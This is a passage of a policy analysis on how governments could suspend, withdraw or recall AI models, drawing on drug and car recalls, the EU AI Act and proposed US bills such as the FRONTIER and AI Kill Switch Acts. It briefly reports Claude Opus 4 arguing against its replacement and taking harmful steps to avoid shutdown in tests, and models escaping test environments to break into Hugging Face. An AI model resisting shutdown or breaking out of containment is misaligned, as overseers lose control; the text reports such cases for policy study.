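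A hearing should follow an emergency order within days. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended the license of a racehorse trainer whose horse failed a drug test. The US Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing but had to assure him a prompt one afterwards, because he could otherwise serve the whole suspension before anyone heard his case. An AI developer could similarly lose most of a model's useful life while waiting for a hearing.

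An emergency order should also lapse unless the government justifies it again. The suspensions of phenformin and Cruise had no fixed end, so it was up to the company to get them lifted. Federal courts offer a stricter model. A restraining order issued without notice to the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days, and the court can extend it once for the same length, or for longer if the other side agrees. Automatic expiry is risky if the danger is real and the government is slow, but a judge could extend the order if the government shows that the danger remains.

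Some evidence is secret because publishing it would be dangerous, such as a working jailbreak that gets a model to help with pathogens. The developer needs to see that evidence to fix the fault, so the government should share it in confidence and publish only a summary. Other evidence is secret because it could expose an intelligence source. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order that forced it to sell wind farms near a Navy site. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. That right helps little if the whole case rests on classified evidence. British courts sometimes appoint a security-cleared lawyer to challenge secret evidence on behalf of someone who can't see it, and an AI law could provide for the same.

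### Executive order or court order first

The case for letting an official act alone rests on speed and expertise. The testers who find a danger can brief a minister within the hour, whereas a judge may need days to understand the evidence. A hosted model is also as easy to turn back on as to turn off, so a short mistaken suspension does limited harm.

But officials can have bad reasons for acting. A government might want to punish a developer that criticized it, help a competitor, or look decisive after a frightening news story. An official who has publicly called a model dangerous will also find it hard to admit a mistake a week later. And the threat of an instant shutdown gives the government leverage over a developer even if it never issues an order, as the FDA's dealings with Sarepta suggest. US consumer law is more cautious. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission thinks a product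 is imminently hazardous, it has to ask a federal court to act.

The expected loss from waiting for a court depends on when the danger falls. In the earlier example, an attack would cost $1 trillion. If a model adds a 1 in 100 chance of an attack each year, spread evenly over the year, then waiting three days for a judge adds about $82 million to the expected loss. That is a lot of money, though perhaps worth it for an independent check on a power this large. But if someone has just posted a jailbreak online, and the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 in those three days alone, waiting would add $10 billion.

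Most evidence about AI models, such as a worrying test result or a gradual rise in misuse, is closer to the $82 million case, and in such cases the government can reasonably go to court first. In the rarer case, it needs the power to act at once. A law could allow an official to suspend a model for three days by giving written reasons, and require a judge's approval for any longer suspension. The government would have to show a substantial likelihood of serious harm before the ordinary procedure could finish, which is the standard Corcoran accepted for phenformin.

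## Taking every copy out of use

An official or judge who orders a withdrawal has to specify which product it covers, and then somebody has to find every copy. For drugs and cars, identifying the product is mostly routine. An FDA withdrawal names the approved application. A drug recall is usually narrower and names *lots* (batches made together), so a pharmacist can check the number printed on the bottle. Every car has a 17-character vehicle identification number, which owners can enter on NHTSA's website to look for unrepaired recalls. AI models also have names and version numbers, but each developer decides what a name covers.

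### Which copies count as the same model

The narrowest withdrawal order would cover one exact file of weights. Engineers can identify a file by its *hash*, a short code computed from its contents. Identical copies have the same hash, but changing one number among hundreds of billions produces a different one. Anyone could therefore evade an order based on hashes alone, so the order also has to cover compressed or slightly altered copies.

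An order could instead cover a model together with its safeguards. The newsletter Claude Marketplaces described Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model when they launched in June 2026. If one of two such products has a weak classifier, the order can apply to that product alone and end when the developer installs a better classifier. But if the problem is an ability that no classifier reliably contains, an order against one product leaves the same weights in use in the other.

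Customers also fine-tune models, and hosts retire these versions differently. OpenAI's own service shuts down a fine-tuned model on the same day as the model underneath it, while Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, retires fine-tuned models on a separate schedule. Removing the original weights disables a fine-tuned model stored as a small file of adjustments, because the file works only on top of those weights, but a model stored as a complete new set of weights keeps running. A sensible withdrawal order would cover every model derived from the original unless its owner can show that the changes removed the danger.

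Models trained on another model's answers are harder to include, because an inspector can't reliably tell from a file whose answers went into its training. A regulator would do better to test such a model and make a separate case against it.

Developers also distribute models through cloud partners. Fable 5, for example, was available from its first day through Amazon, Google, Microsoft and GitHub as well as from Anthropic. Retirement dates can differ between platforms. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns customers of cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them, and in November 2026 somebody asked on the OpenAI Developer Community forum whether GPT-5 mini would end on a different date on Azure. Mismatched dates are a nuisance in a planned retirement, but in an emergency the model stays in use until the slowest partner acts, so the order has to bind the partners directly or make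 the developer responsible for them.

A single name can also cover a family of products. OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o in stages over more than a year, according to its schedule for developers and *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

| Date | What ends |
| --- | --- |
| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o in ordinary ChatGPT conversations |
| April 3, 2026 | GPT-4o in custom assistants built by business and education customers |
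| January 14, 2027 | The text versions that other companies' software uses |
| January 20, 2027 | The audio and real-time versions |
| February 26, 2027 | The transcription versions |

ChatGPT's voice and image features continue. OpenAI considers the models behind them different from GPT-4o, although they have a similar base. The company may well be right, but if an order named only "GPT-4o", OpenAI would decide whether the order covered those models.

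### How many recalled cars get repaired

Recalls miss many units even when everyone knows what to look for. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) analyzes 3,297 recalls of cars and light trucks from 2010 to 2022. The completion rate is the share of recalled vehicles that manufacturers repaired, or inspected and found in order. Exported, scrapped and stolen vehicles don't count. Major manufacturers had a completion rate of about 61% by the fifth quarterly report after repairs began. The yearly rate ranged from 52% in 2015 to 69% in 2022.

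Vehicle age makes the biggest difference to completion rates. In recalls from 2018 to 2022, the rate was 84% when the oldest vehicle was at most three years old, 63% at four to nine years, and 34% at ten years or more. New cars return for warranty work to dealers who know who bought them, while old cars change hands and go to independent garages. Delays also lower the rate, which was roughly 67% when a repair was ready within 60 days of the manufacturer's report to the agency, but about 45% when it took a year.

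These figures are rough because manufacturers supply them and NHTSA can't check them. The agency also doesn't know how many vehicles of each age a recall contains, so it uses the age of the oldest vehicle.

### Why Takata airbags stayed on the road

Airbags made by the Japanese company Takata could explode in a crash and throw metal at drivers and passengers. Buretta, the independent monitor of the recalls, put the number of defective inflators in the United States at 67 million, in vehicles from 19 manufacturers, in *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (2020). By December 2020 the manufacturers had repaired or accounted for about 50 million inflators. In February 2026 more than 5 million vehicles still had the defective airbags, according to Digital Dealer's *CARFAX* (2026). Over the same period, US deaths tied to the airbags rose from 18 to 28, with the later figure reported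 in Fox Business' *Stellantis issues 'do not drive' warning for 225,000 vehicles*.

Parts were scarce at first, so NHTSA had manufacturers repair the most dangerous cars first. After that, the main problem was finding the owners. Once a recall of older cars was about 60% complete, registration records were wrong for roughly half of the remaining vehicles. Within a year, 20% to 30% of the ownership records for unrepaired older cars changed. A car could also pass through several dealers without the state learning of it.

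Many owners whom the manufacturers did reach didn't bring their cars in. Early letters were often in English only and described the defect in technical language. Half of the owners surveyed would travel no more than ten miles for the repair, and 38% would wait no more than two hours. One manufacturer sent people to knock on doors and ask why. Of the owners they found, 29% hadn't understood the urgency, another 29% said the car didn't run, 28% didn't deal with dealerships, and 14% couldn't do without the car.

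Making the repair easy and having somebody other than the manufacturer ask for it worked best. In the monitor's door-to-door trials, 85% of the owners contacted booked a repair, and mechanics did three-quarters of the completed repairs at the owner's home or workplace. Letters bearing the logo of a state motor vehicle department roughly tripled the rate of repairs. A letter from the water district in Compton, California, more than tripled the local rate compared with the rest of the state. Blunt warnings may help too. Among 2006 Ford Rangers that owners had been told not to drive, the repair rate rose from 6% to 82% in ten months of 2018, according to NHTSA. That effort was hard to repeat everywhere. In February 2026 Fiat Chrysler was still telling owners of about 225,000 vehicles to stop driving them, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Alert*.

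NHTSA compared the Takata recalls with all other recalls and found lower completion rates for Takata airbags at nearly every manufacturer. At Mercedes-Benz, the rate was 12% for Takata airbags and 70% for other recalls. Buretta compared them only with recalls of similarly old cars and found that the Takata recalls did far better. Both findings can be right. Buretta's comparison is the fairer test of the extra effort put into the Takata recalls, although Buretta oversaw that effort.

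### Recalling drugs from pharmacies and patients

In a drug recall, the company usually notifies its wholesalers, who notify the pharmacies they supplied. The recall may stop at the wholesaler, continue to the pharmacy, or reach patients, depending mainly on how dangerous the product is. The company then checks whether its notice arrived. Under FDA policy, it may have to contact every business that received the product, a sample of them, or none.

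A drug recall is weakest at its last step, reaching patients. American pharmacists often count pills from a large bottle into a small one with no lot number on the label, so patients can't tell whether a recall covers their pills. The pharmacy may have to warn everyone who received the drug during the affected period.

On the other hand, people use drugs up, so a month's supply that a recall misses is mostly gone after a month. A defective car can stay dangerous for 20 years, and a file of model weights doesn't wear out.

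### Switching off a hosted model

A hosted model has no owners to trace, so the developer and its cloud partners can cut off every user within hours. By contrast, even Tesla's software recall took about two years to reach nearly all the cars.

But some people may still be able to use a "retired" model. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired the model on January 5, 2026, and still offers it to all paying subscribers of its chat service. OpenAI may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. These arrangements are harmless when a company retires a model to save money, but a safety order has to state who may still use the model and whether that includes the developer's own staff.

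A retirement standard also has to cover what happens to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between taking a model off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, and destroying the model and its data. They also list a ban on returning it to service until an independent review approves. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. An order to destroy them would override that promise, and it would make reinstatement impossible if the regulator turned out to be wrong. Investigators would also lose the best evidence of what the model could do. But thieves can steal stored weights. For most models, it is probably better to store the weights offline and have an outsider check who has access, with destruction as a last resort.

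### What remains possible for open-weight models

The maker of an open-weight model can't retrieve copies that people have downloaded, but a regulator can still act at three points, each with less reach than the last.

Hosting sites can delete the model's page, which quickly stops casual downloads. Because a few sites dominate, a handful of removal orders would stop most of these downloads. But anyone who already has a copy can post it elsewhere. When Meta's first Llama weights leaked in 2023, the company sent takedown requests to sites that carried them, but the copies kept spreading.

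Cloud providers can refuse to run the model, but how much this achieves depends on the model's size. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 800 gigabytes, or ten data-center chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Few individuals own that much hardware. Compressing each weight to half a byte shrinks the model to 200 gigabytes, which fits on three chips, not counting working memory. With the same compression, a model with 8 billion weights needs only 4 gigabytes and runs on a laptop, without a cloud provider. Providers would also have to recognize the model. They don't normally inspect what customers run, and a hash check fails if someone changes the weights even slightly.

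The maker can offer later versions only as hosted services, or leave texts about pathogens out of the training data for its next open-weight release. Most ordinary users will switch on their own because newer models are better. But the old model keeps its abilities, and somebody who wants it for an attack has no reason to upgrade. Licenses add little protection. Some let the maker end a user's rights after a breach, which matters to companies but would hardly deter a criminal.

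How much a partial recall helps depends on the kind of harm. Repairing 79% of a set of equally dangerous airbags prevents about 79% of the deaths, since each airbag endangers only the people in its own car. If 99% of those who hold a dangerous open-weight model delete it, any would-be attackers will most likely be among the 1% who keep it. But if the model encourages despairing users to harm themselves, every app that drops it protects some people. Companies running such apps would probably respond to a clear official warning, as many car owners did. For the most severe kinds of misuse, the only dependable safeguard is the decision whether to release the weights.

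### What users lose

Withdrawing a drug can itself do harm. Some of the women who had to give up Lotronex in 2000 had no other drug that worked for them. Other medicines are dangerous to stop suddenly. In 2019 the FDA warned doctors against abruptly cutting off opioid-dependent patients, after reports of withdrawal symptoms, severe distress and suicide. Because the drugs were dangerous and the patients depended on them, doses needed to be reduced gradually.

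OpenAI ran into a milder version of this problem with GPT-4o. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model from ChatGPT without warning. Willison pointed out that this could be a sudden and unpleasant loss for people who relied on the model for advice about their lives. At about the same time, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The users who protested most may therefore have included some of those with the most to gain from a change, and some of those whom an abrupt one could hurt most. (Nobody has published figures on how many belonged to either group.)

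OpenAI reversed the removal for paying customers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Nairametrics (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, assured users of ample notice before any future retirement. OpenAI announced the final removal on January 29, 2026, 15 days before GPT-4o left ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons: newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

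That small share is still many people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in Fortune, estimated about 100,000 a day, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would be 800,000. Some of them organized as the #keep4o movement, and its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking its promise of ample notice. The complaint had some merit. Users had known since August that the company wanted to drop the model, but 15 days' notice seems short when business customers got nine weeks for their custom assistants.

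When a model is retired, companies that build on it must test a replacement and often rewrite their software, so AI developers have policies on advance notice. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialized versions, but previews may get only two weeks. It can move faster if safety or legal compliance requires it. OpenAI gave GPT-5's customers exactly six months, but it announced the January 2027 shutdown of the text versions of GPT-4o only three months ahead. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum that this was less than the required notice, which seems correct under the current policy.

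Customers with fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o will lose them on the same day. They can't simply fine-tune a newer model instead, because OpenAI closes self-serve fine-tuning to its last customers on January 6, eight days before the shutdown.

Anthropic names further downsides of retirement, including lost research on old models and, most speculatively, harm to the models themselves if they have morally relevant experiences. It also reports a safety risk that drugs and cars don't pose. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and, when the scenario left it no other option, took harmful steps to avoid being shut down. These tests are weak evidence about real use, but they are a good reason to keep shutdown controls where the model can't reach them.

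Developers retire models even without a safety order, largely because serving each additional one costs money. A business that uses a hosted model must therefore plan to replace it eventually, and a safety order mainly takes away the time to do so. Regulators could require critical users to test their fallback in advance.

### When countries disagree

A drug approval applies only in the territory of the regulator that granted it, so each regulator must decide for itself whether to withdraw a drug. Fewer than one in ten of the withdrawn medicines that Onakpoya and colleagues studied were taken off the market worldwide. The FDA withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1977, for example, because in rare cases it destroys the white blood cells that fight infection, but doctors in Germany, Spain and Brazil still use it widely. Estimates of the risk vary greatly, and alternatives such as ibuprofen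 and opioids have dangers too. Regulators can reasonably disagree about such a drug, and a country that bans it can at least have customs officers try to stop it at the border.

Products that leave a country are no longer counted in its recall statistics. NHTSA's completion rate, for example, excludes exported cars, even though an unrepaired airbag is just as dangerous to the next driver.

For a hosted AI model, the location of the developer and its servers matters most. The developer's home government can end access everywhere. The US order of June 2026 required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the two models off for everyone, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). The government of a country that only imports a model has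 less power. It can order the developer to block local users and app stores to remove the app, and large companies will usually comply because they have local business to lose. But individuals can get around the block with software that disguises their location.

If the model is open-weight and comes from abroad, a government can ban local companies from using it and local sites from hosting it. Honest users will mostly obey, but attackers can download it from a site in another country or keep the copy they have.

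Withdrawal by one country may also send customers elsewhere. The day after the US order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, under a license that lets anyone use and alter it. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the release as a response to the order and argue that the affair did lasting damage to trust in American AI. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the order affected at most the timing and the marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the rise of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth probably came before June, and the figures can't show the withdrawal's effect. Their claim about trust may be right, but they published it less than three weeks after the order, which is too soon to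 know whether the damage will last.

Such a shift could reduce safety, because users who leave a hosted model for an open-weight one may no longer be covered by classifiers and usage logs. Before a government withdraws a hosted model alone, it should test what users would switch to. If the danger is real, it can share the version numbers and test results with other governments, starting with those where the main hosting sites and cloud companies are based.

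## Legal powers to withdraw an AI model

A European Union statute lists the withdrawal and recall of AI models among a regulator's powers. The United States has no statute written for that purpose, but its government took two models offline in June 2026 under export-control law. Members of Congress have since proposed several other ways to take models offline.

### How the EU can test a model

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national authorities handle most AI systems. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with *systemic risk*, who must assess and reduce that risk. Article 3 defines it as a risk that is specific to the abilities of the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's wide reach or from foreseeable harm to health,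 safety, security, rights or society.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. The office may check whether the provider is meeting its duties if the documents it has obtained don't settle the question. It may also investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of outside experts. In either case, it must first consult a board of member state representatives. Neither ground requires that anyone has been harmed, so the office could start an evaluation because of a worrying test result.

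Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026), the Commission's testers can demand the source code, the weights, the servers that run the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what they do, so that it can't see which attacks they try and block only those. Outside researchers usually get far less access.

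### What the Commission may request

After an evaluation, or without one, the Commission can turn to the powers in the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", it may request that a provider do any of the following:

- comply with the basic duties of all model providers, such as keeping technical documentation
- reduce a risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level"
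- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it

The Act doesn't define "serious and substantiated concern". On an ordinary reading, the Commission needs evidence from its evaluation but doesn't have to prove that the model will cause harm. This is close to the "serious questions" standard from the Baytril case, but in that case, the drug's maker then had to prove it was safe. Article 93 doesn't specify which side loses if the evidence remains unclear.

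The phrase applies only to requests to reduce a risk. On a literal reading, the Commission needs an evaluation and a serious concern before it can ask for a better classifier, but needs neither before it asks a company to withdraw the model. A court would probably soften this odd result, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, and a withdrawal is hardly "necessary" if a repair would do. To show that no repair would do, the Commission would usually need the same kind of evidence.

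The literal reading could still matter when the problem is a company's conduct. If a provider persistently refused to document its model, the Commission could arguably request the model's withdrawal without finding it dangerous, much as the FDA can withdraw a drug over missing records.

The Act also gives providers the procedural rights that makers of ordinary products have under EU market surveillance law, according to *Article 94*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. Those rights include written reasons and, except in urgent cases, at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts.

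Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may hold a *structured dialogue* with the model's provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often settle by changing their behavior, without the Commission finding that they broke the law.

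Binding commitments would suit a model with a weak safeguard. A developer could promise that a new classifier will block a stated share of the testers' attacks, and keep selling the model while it works to fulfil that promise. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the company breaks its promise or the systemic risk changes significantly. The FDA's informal agreements with drug companies leave much less for outsiders to enforce.

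### Fines and urgent measures

Although Article 93 measures are requests, a company that ignores one can be fined. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a company that breaks the Act's rules, withholds information or refuses access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for the last two, but the official text doesn't contain that figure. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

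Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of annual turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A company might still prefer to pay. If one model's EU sales made up 10% of a company's turnover, the maximum fine would equal less than four months of those sales. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which could make continued refusal more expensive, but sets no rate for them. Most large developers would presumably comply anyway, since they have other business in Europe and other disputes with the Commission.

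The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings before imposing a fine and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The company sees the documents cited in the findings, with other people's secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted if they agree not to share it with the company. This resembles the British practice of appointing a security-cleared lawyer to deal with secret evidence, except that the company chooses the lawyer.

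The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before opening proceedings if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to the provider having infringed the Act. The regulation sets no time limit for such an order and doesn't require a judge to confirm it.

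The Commission's power to order interim measures is the EU's nearest equivalent to the imminent-hazard power in US drug law, but it requires an apparent breach as well as a danger. The difference may be small in practice, because leaving a severe systemic risk unaddressed is probably a breach. A company could challenge the power's legal basis, because the AI Act's articles on model providers don't mention interim measures. The Commission introduced them in a regulation that was supposed to set out the details of evaluations and fines.

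### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over models began on August 2, 2026, but PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that full enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025. By then developers will have retired many of the hosted ones, so the delay may mainly affect older open-weight models.

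The European Commission plans to use its formal powers sparingly. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions about compliance and may use its powers if these aren't sufficient. The office may have little choice, since Christoph describes the unit overseeing the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller.

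The first serious test came from two sets of security incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed break-ins by Claude models during its own tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October, without naming the companies, that the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The scientific panel also held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI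 scientific panel*.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So four months after its powers began, the Commission had not announced any request for either company to restrict or withdraw a model.

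Whether the Act covers these incidents is in dispute. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the break-ins are exempt because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives that view some support, because it requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. The exemption is also hard to apply to tests of a model that the company already sells, so the lawyers' argument is much stronger for unreleased models.

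Even if the Commission wins that argument, withdrawal may be the wrong remedy. One of the OpenAI models involved was unreleased, so the company couldn't have withdrawn it from the market. The fault in Anthropic's case was partly a misconfigured test, which the company could fix without taking anything away from customers. Better isolation of test environments would address both problems, and the Commission could obtain it through binding commitments.

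### The American voluntary framework

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created a system for government review of AI models before release. According to California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*, participating companies give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before the planned release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get a model before the public does. The order says that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

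The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government has created one anyway. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until it reportedly received approval. The center, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do, because every developer now knows what may happen to a company that refuses a government request.

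The argument is persuasive about the largest American developers, though it rests on only two cases and a White House official has denied that companies need permission. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but didn't publish it, and was still refusing to release details in November, according to The Information. In this respect the arrangement gives companies less than a license would, because a company that doesn't know the standard can't show that it has met it. The center also worries that a president could secretly favor political allies when choosing who gets early access. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had.

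The secrecy would also complicate any later attempt to withdraw a model the government had reviewed. When the FDA reconsiders a drug, it compares new evidence with a written approval for stated uses. An informal clearance leaves no public finding about which dangers the government tested for or which safeguards it relied on. A developer could claim that officials had accepted a risk, and officials could reply that they had never approved anything.

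The voluntary framework doesn't give anyone the power to take a released model offline either. The center thinks Congress should grant a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the president. State law doesn't provide such a power. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the laws on catastrophic AI risk in California, New York and Illinois as dealing with published safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits.

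### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). The draft would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire licensed auditors. For three years, it would also have overridden state laws that specifically regulate AI development. Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but harmful on balance as written because of that override.

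Bullock also found a gap in the draft's enforcement powers. The government could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or denying one access to records. But if the auditor reported that the model's safeguards were inadequate, the developer might not have had to fix them. Bullock lists no power to suspend a model among the draft's main safety provisions.

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes as part of the same framework. The bill keeps the audits and incident reports, would still replace state rules on those subjects with a national standard, and adds an emergency power. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could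 suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could come sooner, based on a preliminary determination.

The power would cover development and internal use as well as public release. It could therefore have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model that helped break into Hugging Face, if the danger had been great enough.

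PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary by a company that tracks legislation, gives the same thresholds for a catastrophic risk as California's SB 53 (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). It says a provisional order would last about 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, which the secretary could renew. Companies could challenge an order in a federal court in Washington. These limits are a protection that neither the phenformin suspension nor the Cruise suspension had, but 45 days is more than three times the usual limit for a federal restraining order issued without notice.

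The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but sets no minimum likelihood or time limit for the disaster. A court couldn't use the phenformin test, which requires that serious harm be likely before the ordinary procedure could finish, because the bill has no ordinary withdrawal procedure. The court would have to invent a time limit or defer to the secretary.

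Suppose government testers find the jailbreak described earlier, which gets a model to guide untrained people through making a pathogen. The pathogen could clearly kill more than 50 people. Under the definition, a secretary who wanted to act could call the risk "present" as soon as the jailbreak worked, while one who didn't could say that nothing was impending until somebody tried to use it.

The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that under the bill, the government would learn of many early signs of trouble but could suspend a model only when the danger became catastrophic and imminent. Developers would have to report several kinds of incident that hurt nobody, including theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model.

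The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In late August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) gives no date for a vote. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by late October. If it still hasn't when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

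### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the same day in July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill with a narrower purpose, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to do so in an emergency.

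The secretary would act through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers. The bill lists loss of control over a model as an emergency. Whether other incidents count would depend heavily on the agency's rules, so it's hard to tell whether a dangerous jailbreak found in a test would qualify.

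The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) treats shutdowns more carefully than the other bills do. Its possible measures include suspension and shutdown, but also moving a dependent operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. It notes that a shutdown could itself disrupt critical infrastructure. Both provisions could benefit a hospital or power company.

The American penalties could also grow larger than the EU's. A company could owe up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. For a company with $100 billion in yearly turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $3 billion. At the maximum rate, the penalty for defying a shutdown order would pass that amount after 150 days and keep growing.

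The bill in effect combines a vehicle-style safety standard with an emergency order. It would require a working kill switch before anything goes wrong, much as vehicle standards require brakes, and inspectors could test the switch without proving that the model is dangerous. But a kill switch can't stop open-weight copies that people have already downloaded. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill hadn't reached the House floor by mid-September and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

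### The Senate talks

John Thune, the Republican majority leader, negotiated a Senate AI bill over the summer with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports the terms, which Reuters learned from aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

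The senators hadn't agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests, and they had published no text by mid-September. The reported terms concern the release of models, so they may not have covered models already in use. If they didn't, the government couldn't have used the new power to address a danger discovered after launch.

By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. That would leave very little time for a bill the two parties hadn't agreed on.

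An older Senate bill, which Congress hasn't passed, would go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025 by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make developers above a certain level of computing power submit their systems to a program in the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers couldn't deploy a system without complying, and would pay steep daily fines if they did. This is the closest of the American proposals to drug approval. It could also create an official record of how a model performed before release, which a later withdrawal would need.

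### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

In June 2026, the same month that it lost two models to a government order, Anthropic (2026) published proposals for regulating frontier AI. They would apply to companies that use more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to publish risk reports at least every six months and let an independent evaluator review them.

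One of the options in the framework would let a government agency act against a developer on any of four grounds:

- It hasn't completed or published the required reports or evaluations.
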